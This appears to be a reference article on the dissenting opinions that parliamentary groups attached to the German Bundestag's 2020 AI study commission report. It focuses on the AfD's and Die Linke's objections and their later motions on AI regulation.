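# Dissenting opinions in the German Bundestag's 2020 report on artificial intelligence

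## How the commission worked and how members recorded dissent

The Study Commission on Artificial Intelligence was a temporary body of the Bundestag, the German federal parliament. From 2018 to 2020 it examined how artificial intelligence (AI) affects society, the economy and the environment, and drew up recommendations for lawmakers. A study commission (*Enquete-Kommission*) brings together members of parliament and outside experts to examine a broad subject. It advises parliament but cannot pass laws. The AI commission published its final report on 28 October 2020 as Bundestag printed paper (*Drucksache*) 19/23700.

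The report has about 800 pages. It contains 71 dissenting opinions and 6 replies alongside the common positions, according to Schröder and Röspel (2020), two commission members who compiled extracts from the report for trade unionists. A dissenting opinion (*Sondervotum*) is a signed text in which some members depart from an agreed passage or add to it. A reply (*Replik*) is other members' signed answer to such an opinion.

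Most of the dissent ran along party lines. The Bundestag then had six parliamentary groups (*Fraktionen*), each consisting of members of one party or of allied parties. The Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD) governed together. The right-wing Alternative for Germany (AfD), the liberal FDP, the left-wing party Die Linke and the Greens were in opposition.

### Members and project groups

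In May 2018 the two governing groups resolved to propose a study commission, in a paper on the website of the CSU-Landesgruppe (2018), the Bavarian part of the CDU/CSU group. They wrote that AI would become a decisive factor in competition between companies and that they wanted Germany to be an international pioneer in it. The Bundestag established the commission on 26 June 2018, according to the executive summary of the final report (Bundestag, 2020). Sören Bartol, a deputy leader of the SPD group, dated the decision two days later in *Künstliche Intelligenz ist was wir daraus machen* (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, 2018). He credited it jointly to the CDU/CSU, SPD, FDP and Die Linke, without listing the AfD or the Greens. The commission first met on 27 September 2018, as René Röspel of the SPD announced in *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein* (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion,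 2018).

The commission had 38 members: 19 members of parliament and 19 experts. Daniela Kolbe of the SPD chaired it, with Stefan Sauer of the CDU/CSU as deputy. The experts came from universities, companies, foundations, industry associations and a trade union. The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), a membership list from June 2020, places every expert with a parliamentary group, seven with the CDU/CSU, four with the SPD and two with each of the other four groups. A group's dissenting opinion usually carries the signatures of the experts listed with it as well.

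The commission divided most of its work among six project groups, each of which wrote a report on one field. Each parliamentary group chaired one project group.

| Project group | Part of the report | Chair |
|---|---|---|
| Business | C II | Ronja Kemmer (CDU/CSU) |
| Government | C III | Anke Domscheit-Berg (Die Linke) |
| Health | C IV | Anna Christmann (Greens) |
| Work, education and research | C V | René Röspel (SPD) |
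| Mobility | C VI | Daniela Kluckert (FDP) |
| Media | C VII | Joana Cotar (AfD) |

Each project group in the list had 13 members, not counting deputies: five under the CDU/CSU, three under the SPD, two under the AfD and one under each of the other groups. The governing groups together had eight seats, but the CDU/CSU had only five, so it would have needed partners in a contested vote, though not necessarily the SPD. This partly explains how the largest governing group could dissent from a report that its own coalition had asked for.

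The remaining parts of the report are shorter or more general. Part A is the executive summary, and part B describes the commission's brief and working methods. Part C I, the general report (*Mantelbericht*), covers what the fields have in common. It first clarifies the term "artificial intelligence", then discusses data, discrimination, risk, law, ethics, society, ecological sustainability, research and the Covid-19 pandemic.

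The commission and its project groups met a combined 94 times in two years. Because of the pandemic, they held many of these meetings online, and the commission had to cancel its focus groups and a trip to Russia and Finland. It published the experts' presentations and, after each phase of project group work, a summary of provisional results. In spring 2020 it opened a digital platform for public comments, which Petra Sitte of Die Linke and Anna Christmann of the Greens later criticised as too late. On 28 September 2020, a month before publication, the members presented their findings in a livestreamed event. The event's programme, *Mit Künstlicher Intelligenz jetzt Zukunft gemeinsam gestalten!* (Bundestag, 2020), listed a separate closing statement for each parliamentary group.

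### How a dissent entered the report

A passage normally started in a project group, whose members discussed their field, heard invited experts and wrote an analysis with recommendations. The full commission picked subjects from these discussions that cut across fields and treated them in the general report. It then condensed selected recommendations into the seven thematic chapters of the executive summary. If members still objected to a passage, it stayed in the report as the agreed text, and they signed a separate opinion against it.

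The executive summary cites no rule of procedure that entitles members to record dissent, but three of its footnotes identify dissenting opinions on its chapters and list everyone who signed. One opinion is directed at both the chapter "People and Society" and section 4.2.6 of the media project group's report, so its signatories objected to the original recommendations on media markets as well as the condensed version. Eight CDU/CSU members of parliament signed it, along with four of the seven experts in the CDU/CSU row.

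The three experts who did not sign, Alexander Filipović, Tina Klüwer and Jörg Müller-Lietzkow, were the only experts from the CDU/CSU row in the media project group, which had written the contested recommendations. Their reasons are unknown, and a missing signature does not prove that someone agreed with the recommendations. But Filipović and Müller-Lietzkow did sign the other CDU/CSU opinion in the footnotes, on data, so those two were not avoiding dissents altogether. The footnotes describe both texts as opinions "from the CDU/CSU parliamentary group", but the experts evidently decided case by case whether to sign.

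Three people signed Die Linke's opinion on the chapter "Business and Work": the members of parliament Petra Sitte and Jessica Tatti and the expert Florian Butollo. Katharina Zweig, the other expert listed for the party, did not sign it.

Other members could reply to a dissenting opinion, and the report includes these replies. It contains 71 opinions but only six replies. If each reply answered a single opinion, 65 opinions went unanswered, and for those the reader has only the agreed passage and the objection.

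One dissenting opinion can cover several chapters, as the CDU/CSU's two examples do, so the total of 71 is not a count of contested passages. The total is also not broken down by parliamentary group, and a breakdown would partly reflect how freely each group used dissenting opinions. Mario Brandenburg of the FDP told parliament that the group had used them deliberately and sparingly, since it made no sense to look for a compromise for two years and then write a treatise on how one would have done everything better. The speech is in the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht* (2020), the verbatim record of the plenary debate on the report.

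Members could sign an opinion and still support the report. Peter Felser of the AfD said in the same debate that his party had approved the report and attached several "additional opinions" (*Zusatzvoten*) to it. He called the report the lowest common denominator of all the groups. Brandenburg likewise said that the FDP backed the report as a whole.

Members of both governing and opposition groups filed dissenting opinions. Two of the three opinions in the executive summary's footnotes come from the CDU/CSU, which was in government. In the debate, Nadine Schön referred to the CDU/CSU's dissents and Anna Christmann to one by the Greens. Including Die Linke, which filed an opinion on business and work, at least five of the six parliamentary groups dissented somewhere in the report.

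Members recorded some disagreements in signed opinions only later, or never. A footnote in the business project group's provisional summary of December 2019, the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“* (2019), records that an unnamed minority considered only AI that serves the common good worth funding, rather than AI as such. In the executive summary's chapter on regulation, the commission reported in the main text that a proposal to sort AI systems into risk classes in advance was "controversial" among its members. These classes would group systems by their potential for harm and determine which rules apply to them. The Data Ethics Commission, a separate expert body advising the federal government, had recommended such classes. The chapter has no footnote with a dissenting opinion, although the dispute was one of the sharpest in the commission.

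### What the members agreed on

Five positions in the commission's report matter most for understanding the dissents, and all of them are in the Bundestag's executive summary.

The first is human-centred AI. The commission wanted AI applications to serve human well-being and dignity above all, to benefit society, and to preserve or even strengthen people's control over their own lives. It also made the economic argument that people will trust systems built this way, and that without trust the technology will be neither accepted nor commercially successful. The label for the result was "AI made in Europe".

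Second, the members wanted a European strategy because they thought Germany had little chance of shaping AI on its own. They called for shared digital infrastructure, a joint research strategy, a data policy based on European values, and uniform regulation across Europe.

The commission preferred to regulate AI by sector. It wanted lawmakers to review the existing rules in each sector and add AI-specific requirements where the use of AI creates additional risks. The authorities that already supervise and know each sector would do most of the enforcement. In a passage of the general report that Schröder and Röspel reprint, the commission also warned against placing AI systems under blanket suspicion. It wanted to limit requirements to high-risk applications and to justify any transparency requirement by how critical the system is in the particular case. Risk classes then became a point of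 disagreement. The members had agreed that high-risk uses need stricter rules, but not on whether to fix the categories in advance.

The fourth position concerns liability for damage caused by AI systems. The commission found existing German law fundamentally suitable and saw no urgent need for new provisions specific to AI, on the condition that technical standards make the processes inside AI systems traceable so that they can be proved.

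The federal government should work for a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapon systems, in a way that lets as many states as possible take part.

Beyond these five, the agreed text is more specific than one might expect from a compromise among six parties. Brandenburg counted more than 230 proposals. They include ensuring that humans make personnel decisions and updating co-determination, the legal right of German employees to take part in certain company decisions through works councils. Other proposals are to limit by law the data that political campaigns may use to target voters, and to examine whether deliberately re-identifying people from anonymised data should become a crime.

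Lothar Schröder, one of the SPD's expert members, who sat on the executive board of the service union ver.di until September 2019, compared the report with 21 of the union's demands and gave each a traffic-light colour. He found agreement on 15, partial agreement on 4 and none on 2, which were state-funded part-time training and protection for whistleblowers. This is one participant's judgement, made for a union audience, and a demand such as "AI must meet ethical, democratic and social standards" is easy to satisfy. But the demands he marked green also include early involvement of employees and a binding check for dangers before a company introduces AI. Business-minded members therefore had something to object to, but Die Linke still dissented on the chapter about business and work.

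### Handover and debate

On 28 October 2020 Kolbe handed the report to Wolfgang Schäuble, the president of the Bundestag. Members from all six parliamentary groups and two of the experts, Susanne Dehmel and Stefan Heumann, stood with them, according to the caption in the Bundestag's *Übergabe von Berichten* (2020). Röspel said that day, in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020), that the members had debated, analysed and sometimes quarrelled over the two years.

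The plenary debate followed on the morning of 5 November 2020 and was scheduled for 60 minutes. Kolbe opened it and urged the specialist politicians of every committee to read the report. The Bundestag's record lists 15 speakers: four each from the CDU/CSU and the SPD, two each from the AfD, the FDP and the Greens, and one from Die Linke. The report was on the agenda as an *Unterrichtung*, a document submitted for parliament's information, and its recommendations were not binding. Christmann and other Greens had already argued, in a parliamentary question about the commission's first results, that a study commission can have an effect only if the government takes up its recommendations, examines them carefully and, where possible, acts on them soon. The Bundesregierung's *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* reprints the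 question.

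## What the AfD objected to and proposed

The AfD voted for the commission's report but attached dissents to it. Peter Felser and Marc Jongen set out the group's position in the plenary debate of 5 November 2020. They complained mainly that Europe depends on foreign technology and that AI endangers free speech and civil liberties. Jongen also defended a plan for a central research campus, which the other groups had rejected.

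### The opinions and the people behind them

Felser did not tell parliament which passages the AfD's dissenting opinions contested. None of the three dissenting opinions in the executive summary's footnotes comes from the AfD, so the party's objections probably concern the general report or the project groups' reports. No speaker in the debate mentioned a printed reply to any of the AfD's objections.

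With members in every project group, the AfD could have objected in any field. The Bundestag's membership list of June 2020 names five members of parliament and two experts, who are the likeliest signatories:

| Project group | AfD members |
|---|---|
| Business | Joana Cotar, Knut Löschke (expert) |
| Government | Peter Felser, Marc Jongen |
| Health | Götz Frömming, Boris Hollas (expert) |
| Work, education and research | Jörg Schneider, Boris Hollas (expert) |
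| Mobility | Peter Felser, Knut Löschke (expert) |
| Media | Joana Cotar (chair), Marc Jongen |

Other members disagreed with the AfD about how much it had contributed. According to the Bundestag's record, Stefan Sauer of the CDU/CSU said that the commission had written about 500 pages and that Die Linke and the AfD were largely responsible for more than 90 pages of dissent. He said the commission had "lost" both groups, or rather that they had taken their leave. That description is hard to reconcile with how the AfD voted. Sauer mentioned only Die Linke as abstaining, so his complaint about the AfD seems to concern the amount of dissent.

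Daniela Kluckert of the FDP was more specific. She said the AfD supported the report but had practically refused to do the work, and that it had not written a line or taken part in any discussion in the mobility project group, which she chaired. Jongen called out "Unbelievable!", but both AfD speakers had already had their turn, so the record contains no fuller answer. The Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Mobilität“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020) presents the recommendations as joint ones, which does not settle whether the AfD contributed. Kluckert spoke only for one of the six project groups, and an AfD member chaired another.

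### Dependence on foreign technology

Felser did not object to the commission's aim of human-centred AI based on European values. He doubted that Europe could achieve it while Europeans used American notebooks, searched with Google, shopped at Amazon, argued about politics on American platforms and sent their data over Chinese networks. He said this had not changed in the two years since the commission started, and that little would be left of the opportunities it had described if Europe remained a "digital colony".

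Felser wanted Europe to have its own competitive hardware, software and networks. He gave no cost, timetable or policy instrument in the speech, so it is hard to tell how far his proposal differed in practice from the commission's call for shared digital infrastructure. The difference seems to be that Felser saw technological independence as a precondition of trustworthy AI rather than one useful measure among others.

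Two later speakers took a different view of the same problem, without naming Felser. Sauer thought Germans should stop constantly looking at the United States and China and talking only about what they did not want. They should use the time to build their own AI within Europe, and he saw the cooperation with France as a good start. Danyal Bayaz of the Greens objected to placing Europe at an equal distance from both countries. He argued that the United States shared values such as democracy and human rights with Europe, so Europe should deliberately cooperate with it, for example on speech recognition or fighting cancer. If Bayaz is right, relying on American software is a much smaller problem than relying on Chinese networks, whereas Felser had listed them together as parts of one dependence.

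Felser also demanded that Germany's small and medium-sized companies be protected against the large international technology firms and helped to use AI. On this point the AfD was close to the agreed text. The commission explained, in a passage that Schröder and Röspel (2020) reprint, that companies with large stores of data gain an advantage in AI that rivals without such data can hardly challenge. Smaller firms could respond by pooling their data, but many such plans fail because the firms might be breaking competition law. Hansjörg Durz of the CDU/CSU told parliament that the coalition was already reforming that law. Some AfD members applauded when he said that many small companies should benefit from AI, not just a few large ones.

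### Free speech and surveillance

Felser spoke most sharply about free speech. He warned that AI systems suppress unwelcome statements and that algorithms shut unpopular authors out of public debate. He gave an example from the day before, saying that Twitter had temporarily blocked the sitting US president on election day. Someone from the SPD called out "Rightly so!" Felser wanted neither foreign corporations nor the German government to have such an instrument, and he called for an unconditional guarantee of civil rights and freedom of opinion.

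Durz described what seems to be the same episode differently, saying that Twitter had shown a warning that a post by the president was disputed and might be misleading about an election. Hiding or labelling one post is much milder than blocking a person, so the example supports a weaker conclusion than the one Felser drew. Durz was also unsure that the warning helped. He argued that researchers know little about how platforms polarise debate because the companies do not give them the data. He wanted a research clause in the law on social networks so that lawmakers would understand how people form opinions online before setting rules.

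The media project group, which Cotar of the AfD chaired, recommended measures to ensure that users can find content from publishers, public broadcasters and other "quality media" in all networks (Bundestag, *Projektgruppe „KI und Medien“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse*, 2020). The group justified this with net neutrality and non-discrimination. But someone has to decide which private outlets count as quality media, and a platform might then have to rank their content higher than it otherwise would. Felser did not discuss the recommendation, although it fits badly with his warning and raises his question of who selects what people see.

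On civil liberties, Jongen said the AfD supported the principle of human-centred AI, but that much depends on how one defines a benefit to society. He said China had introduced a social credit system in 2014 and was now using AI to extend it to all citizens, authorities and companies. People who misbehaved got penalty points, which could restrict their travel or end their careers.

To show that Germany was not immune, Jongen cited Thomas Röwekamp, a CDU member of Bremen's state parliament, who had wanted to make the Covid-19 warning app compulsory and fine people who did not use it. Jongen saw this as a sign of a "totalitarian appetite" among those in power. Michael Grosse-Brömer of the CDU/CSU called the comparison crazy. Jongen answered by quoting the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had said that, in the worst case, people would remember 2020 as the year when ubiquitous state surveillance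 began with the help of digitalisation.

One state politician's suggestion is weak evidence of what the federal government intends, and Harari was describing a worst case. But Jongen's underlying point does not depend on either. A government can justify almost any use of AI as beneficial to society, so the agreed principle alone rules out little. Jongen promised that the AfD would defend freedom and democracy against the new dangers, but he proposed no legal safeguard that would make the principle stricter.

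In reply, Sauer cited Jongen and Petra Sitte of Die Linke as examples of mistrust, which he considered the wrong basis for dealing with the future. Jongen did express mistrust in half of his speech, but he spent the other half calling for much more AI.

### Jobs and the central AI campus

Jongen considered the loss of millions of jobs to AI unavoidable. He thought politicians had to make sure that at least as many new ones appeared, above all in Germany. He therefore wanted tax relief and less bureaucracy for AI start-ups, and a massive expansion of research.

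René Röspel of the SPD, who spoke immediately before Jongen, was less certain about the numbers. He said that relatively little was known about how many jobs would disappear, change or emerge. Even if a company replaced 10 forklift drivers with robots and 20 jobs appeared elsewhere, he said, the SPD's main concern was what happened to the 10 drivers. Jongen judged success by the national balance of jobs, and a country could succeed by that measure while those drivers stayed unemployed. He proposed measures for founders and researchers, whereas Röspel proposed training and support for the people affected.

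The AfD's plan for research was to found a central AI campus as a flagship project. Jongen, Frömming and Nicole Höchst were the lead sponsors of the motion, printed paper 19/20762. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2021), the research committee's report on the motion, summarises the AfD's view that Germany had no coherent idea of how AI should develop, partly because the state funded AI research structures without coordinating them. The sponsors acknowledged that the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence existed, but evidently did not think it was enough.

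The AfD saw scattered funding as the problem, so it proposed a central campus to give the research a common location and direction. Jongen called it a "German MIT", after the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and said that Germany needed one for world-class research.

No later speaker in the debate discussed the campus, but other members raised different priorities for research. The commission wanted a joint European research strategy, and Anna Christmann of the Greens praised the report for being more European than the government's nationally oriented AI strategy. Falko Mohrs of the SPD considered the transfer of research into practice a weakness, because smaller companies often lack the necessary know-how. A national campus for top researchers would not by itself create a joint European strategy or give smaller companies that know-how. It could still improve basic research, which was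 the main benefit Jongen claimed for it.

Jongen complained in November 2020 that the other groups had already rejected the campus, but the research committee did not report on the motion until 10 June 2021. He must have meant an earlier rejection, possibly in the study commission. If the commission did reject it, the campus is a plausible subject for one of the AfD's dissenting opinions.

### The other motions

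The AfD began putting its own AI policy to parliament in 2018. Uwe Kamann, Cotar and Uwe Schulz led a motion, printed paper 19/6062, to develop AI research and application for Germany "as a location for innovation" and for the good of society. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2019) shows that the research committee handled it together with motions from the FDP and the Greens. By the time of that report, in February 2019, the study commission had been meeting for more than four months. The three opposition groups were therefore promoting their own programmes in parliament while their members looked for compromises in the commission.

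A third AfD motion, printed paper 19/22452, concerned AI in public administration. The commission's agreed text on this, which Schröder and Röspel also reprint, is fairly restrictive. Citizens must be able to challenge state decisions in court, and where an authority has discretion, the court needs to know the authority's reasons. Learning systems cannot yet give such reasons, so the commission ruled them out for discretionary decisions as long as they remain a black box. It accepted full automation only where a statute expressly allows it and the facts of a case determine the result.

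The law did not yet cover systems that only advise an official. The commission wrote that whether it needs to depends on how far the advice limits the official's own judgement. The more reliably officials follow a system's recommendations, the stronger the case for a statute. Jongen's warnings about state surveillance would suggest strict limits of this kind, but his dislike of bureaucracy more automation.

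The three motions match only part of what the AfD told parliament about the report. Research and innovation appear in both, as does the campus. Free speech, which Felser called a pillar of democracy, is not the subject of any of the motions. Neither of the sponsors, Jongen and Frömming, sat in the relevant project group, which covered work, education and research. The AfD may instead have raised the campus in response to the general report's chapter on research.

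### The AfD's position since then

Separate motions later dealt with free speech. In October 2024 Felser co-signed an AfD motion in the Bundestag, *Keine Beschränkung der Meinungsfreiheit in den sozialen Netzwerken* (2024), which called for efforts to abolish the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on the duties of online platforms. Its sponsors claimed that unwelcome but lawful posts were being suppressed on an enormous scale. They wanted the authorities to respect fundamental rights when implementing the law until it was abolished.

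The concern is the same as in 2020, but the main target has changed. At that time, Felser named foreign corporations first and the German government second. Abolishing the Act would remove duties from those corporations, so by 2024 the AfD apparently considered the regulation of platforms a greater danger than their unregulated power. In the current Bundestag, elected in 2025, the group has proposed a study commission of its own on the state of free speech, in the Bundestag's *Einsetzung einer Enquete-Kommission „Stand der Meinungsfreiheit in Deutschland und Europa“*.

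Some of the people involved have also changed. Cotar no longer belonged to any parliamentary group by November 2023, according to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023). The Bundestag's record of a 2026 plenary debate on AI lists Robin Jünger as the AfD's speaker, directly after the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger.

The clearest recent evidence of the AfD's position on AI regulation is a committee vote that the Bundestag reported on 10 June 2026. The AfD joined the CDU/CSU and the SPD in rejecting a motion by Die Linke, which asked parliament to oppose any loosening of the European Union's AI rules and any exceptions for AI in data protection law. Die Linke and the Greens voted for it. The AfD may have had other reasons for rejecting the motion, so the vote does not prove that it wants every one of those exceptions. The vote fits Jongen's call in 2020 for fewer bureaucratic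 hurdles, but it fits less well with his warning about surveillance, since data protection law is one of the main limits on what a state or a company may do with AI.

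## What Die Linke objected to and proposed

Die Linke abstained on the commission's final report, which the other five parliamentary groups backed. The party's group also signed dissenting opinions, including one on the executive summary's chapter about business and work. Petra Sitte argued in parliament that the majority had put Germany's success as a business location ahead of the common good. Die Linke's group has since asked for stricter rules than the commission recommended and criticised the federal government for ignoring the commission's advice.

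### The dissent on business and work

Sitte, Jessica Tatti and the expert member Florian Butollo signed a dissenting opinion directed at the whole of chapter 4, "Business and Work", of the Bundestag's executive summary. Tatti and Butollo had represented Die Linke in the business project group, so they knew the negotiations behind part of the chapter first-hand.

In the chapter, the commission complained that Germans were too slow to scale up pilot projects, that digital infrastructure was expanding too slowly, and that the country lacked its own computing power and cloud services. It wanted the EU, the federal government and the states to help finance start-ups in their growth phase, and public authorities to buy more from start-ups through simpler, faster tenders. Smaller companies would get advice and AI trainers, and would pool non-personal or anonymised data, for example in cooperatives.

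The commission also proposed "moonshots", which are ambitious projects that benefit society. The state would fund them above all in fields that are not ready for the market or where competition does not yet reward the use of AI.

On work, the commission recommended that machines take over monotonous or dangerous tasks first and that employees keep human contact and human feedback. It wanted to update co-determination because a learning system can keep changing after a company introduces it. Works councils should therefore have a say while a company develops, uses and further develops a system. They should also be able to influence workloads, the organisation of work and the training employees need.

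The recommendation on social security was much more cautious. The commission wanted an expert commission in the next electoral term to review "whether and to what extent" lawmakers could define which vulnerable workers at platform companies need social insurance. Sitte went much further in her speech, promising that Die Linke would campaign for stronger social security systems.

The work project group had already explained in the Bundestag's *Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020) that it expected little from detailed legislation because AI develops too fast and has too many uses. It said lawmakers should concentrate on the essential framework and enable those who set norms to shape AI themselves. At that time only 6 per cent of companies in Germany used or had implemented AI, so the group was mostly discussing changes that had yet to reach workplaces.

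The opinion on business and work was one of several. Hansjörg Durz of the CDU/CSU said in the plenary debate that Die Linke had used dissenting opinions "in many places". Sitte said the potential for conflict had been especially great in the project groups on work and business, but she did not go through the opinions chapter by chapter. No speaker mentioned a printed reply to any of them.

### Funding only AI that serves the common good

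One of those conflicts was between the majority of the business project group and the unnamed minority that wanted the state to fund only AI that serves the common good.

Die Linke very probably belonged to this minority. Sitte told parliament that the group had repeatedly had to press for the common good, and that the majority had ultimately followed the logic of competition between business locations. It is less clear whether anyone else shared the view. According to the Bundestag's summary of its provisional results, the project group on business said that the SPD and the Greens disagreed with another passage, which described data protection as an obstacle. It may have left the minority on funding unnamed because that minority did not match party lines.

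The majority wanted the state to spend more on AI and to target the money better. Germany planned to spend €3 billion by 2025. That was more than France or Britain planned, but in China the city of Tianjin alone intended to spend €12.8 billion and the company Alibaba up to €16 billion. The majority also hoped that public support for start-ups, applied research and infrastructure would encourage smaller companies to invest more of their own money.

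This reflected a disagreement about whether an AI system is neutral, an "empty shell" that can serve any purpose. If it is, the state can fund better technology in general and deal with harmful uses through regulation. But if developers build their own interests and assumptions into a system, funding decisions already influence what it will do. Sitte took the second view in her speech, saying that people make mistakes and pursue interests when they program and use AI, and that faulty algorithms or one-sided data produce questionable results. The project group started out similarly divided and had no generally accepted data to settle the question.

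The minority's rule would be hard to apply to basic research, because the inventors of a better training method cannot know whether a hospital or an advertiser will use it. Someone would also have to decide what counts as the common good, and most companies could describe their products as beneficial. Mario Brandenburg of the FDP raised a different objection in the debate. Without naming Die Linke, he said there had been repeated attempts to "outsource" social problems and political wishes to a technology that is only a tool. This objection seems weaker against the funding rule, since the state can attach conditions to public money without believing that AI will solve social problems.

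The commission adopted part of the idea by requiring its moonshot projects to benefit society. But these projects are an additional programme, and the chapter sets no such condition for start-up funds or help to smaller companies. The state could therefore still support AI whose only benefit was commercial.

### Sitte's speech

According to the Bundestag's record of 5 November 2020, Sitte called AI an epochal technology, though she preferred the term "machine learning". She considered the study commission justified. She wanted society and elected politicians to be able to control AI systems, which requires access to their algorithms. She accused the majority of delaying public participation by at least a year and a half, and Brandenburg and some of the Greens applauded that complaint.

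Sitte doubted that individual AI products "made in Germany" could do much to counter the concentration of power in the data economy. She did not want Europe to copy China, where she said the state used data for total political surveillance, or the United States, where she said companies used it for total economic exploitation and to monitor employees. She wanted European countries to cooperate and to regulate the platform market, which she described as opaque and dominated by a few companies.

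Sitte's main remedy was therefore regulation, whereas Felser's had been European hardware and software. The governing groups accepted some of her demands, at least on competition law. Durz said their reform would make Germany one of the first countries to confront the technology giants with such a law.

Sitte also thought the commission had done too little about inequality and climate change. She warned that an unrestrained ideology of growth would deepen existing injustices in power and wealth if developers ignored the social context of AI. On ecology, the commission's executive summary recommended better data on AI's energy use, more research on how AI could reduce carbon dioxide emissions, and a "Sustainable AI" brand. These measures could help, but they would not stop a company from running a wasteful system.

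Finally, Sitte argued that ethical standards must be binding. She noted that models with risk classes already existed for sensitive areas such as health care and finance, and she wanted regulation to be stricter where the risk was higher. Her clearest example of the commission's caution was autonomous weapons. The commission had used the word *Ächtung* (outlawing), which is common in international negotiations but in her view far too vague. She wanted the commission to call on the government to demand an immediate ban and make it the starting point for talks. Her wording would make it clearer what states were agreeing to, but hesitant states may find the commission's easier to accept.

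### The dispute over the abstention

Sitte did not mention the abstention in her speech, but the replies to her were mainly about it. Stefan Sauer of the CDU/CSU said Die Linke's dissents did not do justice to how hard it had been to negotiate with the group. Tatti interjected that Die Linke did not have to agree with him on everything. Daniela Kluckert of the FDP said the group had refused the compromise even though the commission had taken up many of its demands.

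Durz was more careful, saying that Die Linke had been closely involved in looking for compromises and that its dissenting opinions were perfectly fine. But he could not understand why it still did not approve the report, and he asked where it would lead if parties no longer stood up for compromise. Jan Korte of Die Linke objected that people could surely have their own opinion. Marc Biadacz of the CDU/CSU said he would have preferred a clear yes or no to Die Linke's abstention.

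Kluckert's claim that the commission had accommodated Die Linke is plausible, since the agreed text includes updated co-determination and human control of personnel decisions. But Sitte criticised the report's overall direction, which a group can reject even after winning many individual demands. The vote is also a poor measure of agreement, since the AfD approved the report despite its own objections.

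### The 2023 motion on the EU AI Act

The next large dispute was about the EU AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk and places strict duties on those it classes as high-risk. While the EU institutions were negotiating the final text, Sitte, Domscheit-Berg and colleagues (2023) listed demands for the German government to pursue in *Künstliche Intelligenz nachhaltig und sozial gerecht regulieren* (printed paper 20/7419). Sitte and Anke Domscheit-Berg had both belonged to the study commission.

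Die Linke wanted a public authority to check every high-risk system before it comes onto the market. The party also called for a ban without exceptions on emotion recognition and on biometric identification in public spaces, and for a ban on systems that predict crimes. It wanted people significantly affected by an automated decision to be able to have a human review it, and to receive an understandable explanation that includes the circumstances in which the decision would have gone in their favour.

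The motion's most contested demand was to treat all foundation models, which developers can adapt to many purposes, like high-risk systems. This goes beyond Sitte's 2020 position, because a model would face the same duties whether a company used it to draft advertisements or to select job applicants. Sitte and colleagues argued that providers of generative AI are technically best able to comply with regulation.

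The digital committee recommended on 8 November 2023 that parliament reject the motion, and all five other groups voted that way. Their reasons, in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2023), differ considerably:

| Group | Main objection | Demands it supported |
|---|---|---|
| SPD | Too early to name a supervisory authority; copyright demands too weak | Transparency, labelling, explanations of decisions, training |
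| CDU/CSU | Assess the concrete use, not the model | None mentioned |
| Greens | No blanket high-risk class for foundation models | Training, labelling, a register of AI in public administration |
| FDP | Hostile to technology; developers would leave Europe | None mentioned |
| AfD | Costs for small companies and start-ups; no new authority | None mentioned |

The CDU/CSU gave the most concrete example. It said emotion recognition is sensitive when the authorities use it, but that a health project in southern Germany was using it with autistic children. A ban without exceptions would apply to both. This is a good argument against such a ban, though lawmakers could still ban emotion recognition by the police.

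The arguments are more evenly balanced for foundation models. The harm depends largely on how the model is used, as the CDU/CSU argued. But a fault in the model can carry over into every product built on it, and a small company that buys access may be unable to find the fault.

Die Linke told the committee that the government was representing the EU's internal market very well in the negotiations, but fundamental rights, democracy and the environment less well. It was particularly worried about the use of facial recognition on recordings, which it feared would make comprehensive surveillance of public spaces possible.

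### The 2025 inquiry into the government's own AI

In the same motion, Sitte and colleagues criticised federal ministries and agencies for using AI without applying the study commission's recommendations. The group raised this again on 20 October 2025 in a formal written inquiry, *Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz im Geschäftsbereich der Bundesregierung* (printed paper 21/2310). In it, Lemke, Bünger and colleagues (2025) wrote that the federal administration was using more than 200 AI applications by early 2024, and complained that it had not followed advice from the study commission and two other bodies to develop and use a model of risk classes.

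Die Linke was now defending parts of a report it had declined to approve. This was consistent, since Sitte had mainly criticised the commission for doing too little. But the complaint simplifies what the commission had agreed. Its members were divided over whether to fix risk classes in advance, at least as a general principle of regulation. Lemke and colleagues also listed all three bodies' recommendations together, which makes the study commission's support for risk classes look more settled than it was.

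Die Linke asked whether a risk assessment had ever led a federal authority to change or drop a planned system, and whether officials had considered alternatives with less risk of discrimination. It also asked about energy use, copyright and the wages of the people whose work helped train the systems.

The government answered in printed paper 21/2892. In *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen*, Lemke, Bünger and colleagues (2026) interpreted the answer as showing that the federal administration did not consistently comply with the AI Act. They wrote that it had classified its applications, including chatbots, as low or minimal risk throughout, although the Act required a higher class, and that it had not classified some at all. A higher class does not necessarily mean the high-risk class. A missing classification is still a problem because the class determines which duties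 apply.

### The 2026 motion and its rejection

The inquiry's findings went into a broader motion of 17 March 2026, printed paper 21/4758. None of the three people who signed the 2020 opinion on business and work sponsored the motion, but much of the text is again about work. The sponsors warned that companies were cutting jobs, artists were losing commissions, and employers were increasingly using AI to monitor staff.

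Lemke and colleagues wanted to ban systems that assign tasks to employees based on their behaviour or personal characteristics, and systems that monitor and rate their performance. The study commission had relied more on co-determination, which lets employees negotiate about such systems. A ban would also protect people in companies without a works council, but it would prevent a workforce from agreeing to a system it considered useful.

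The motion extends the argument to people outside the company that uses AI. Workers in poorer countries label training data, often for low pay, and some have to classify disturbing material. The motion calls for AI providers to be liable for labour standards along this supply chain. It also calls for them to get permission from artists and authors, and pay them, before using their works to train generative AI.

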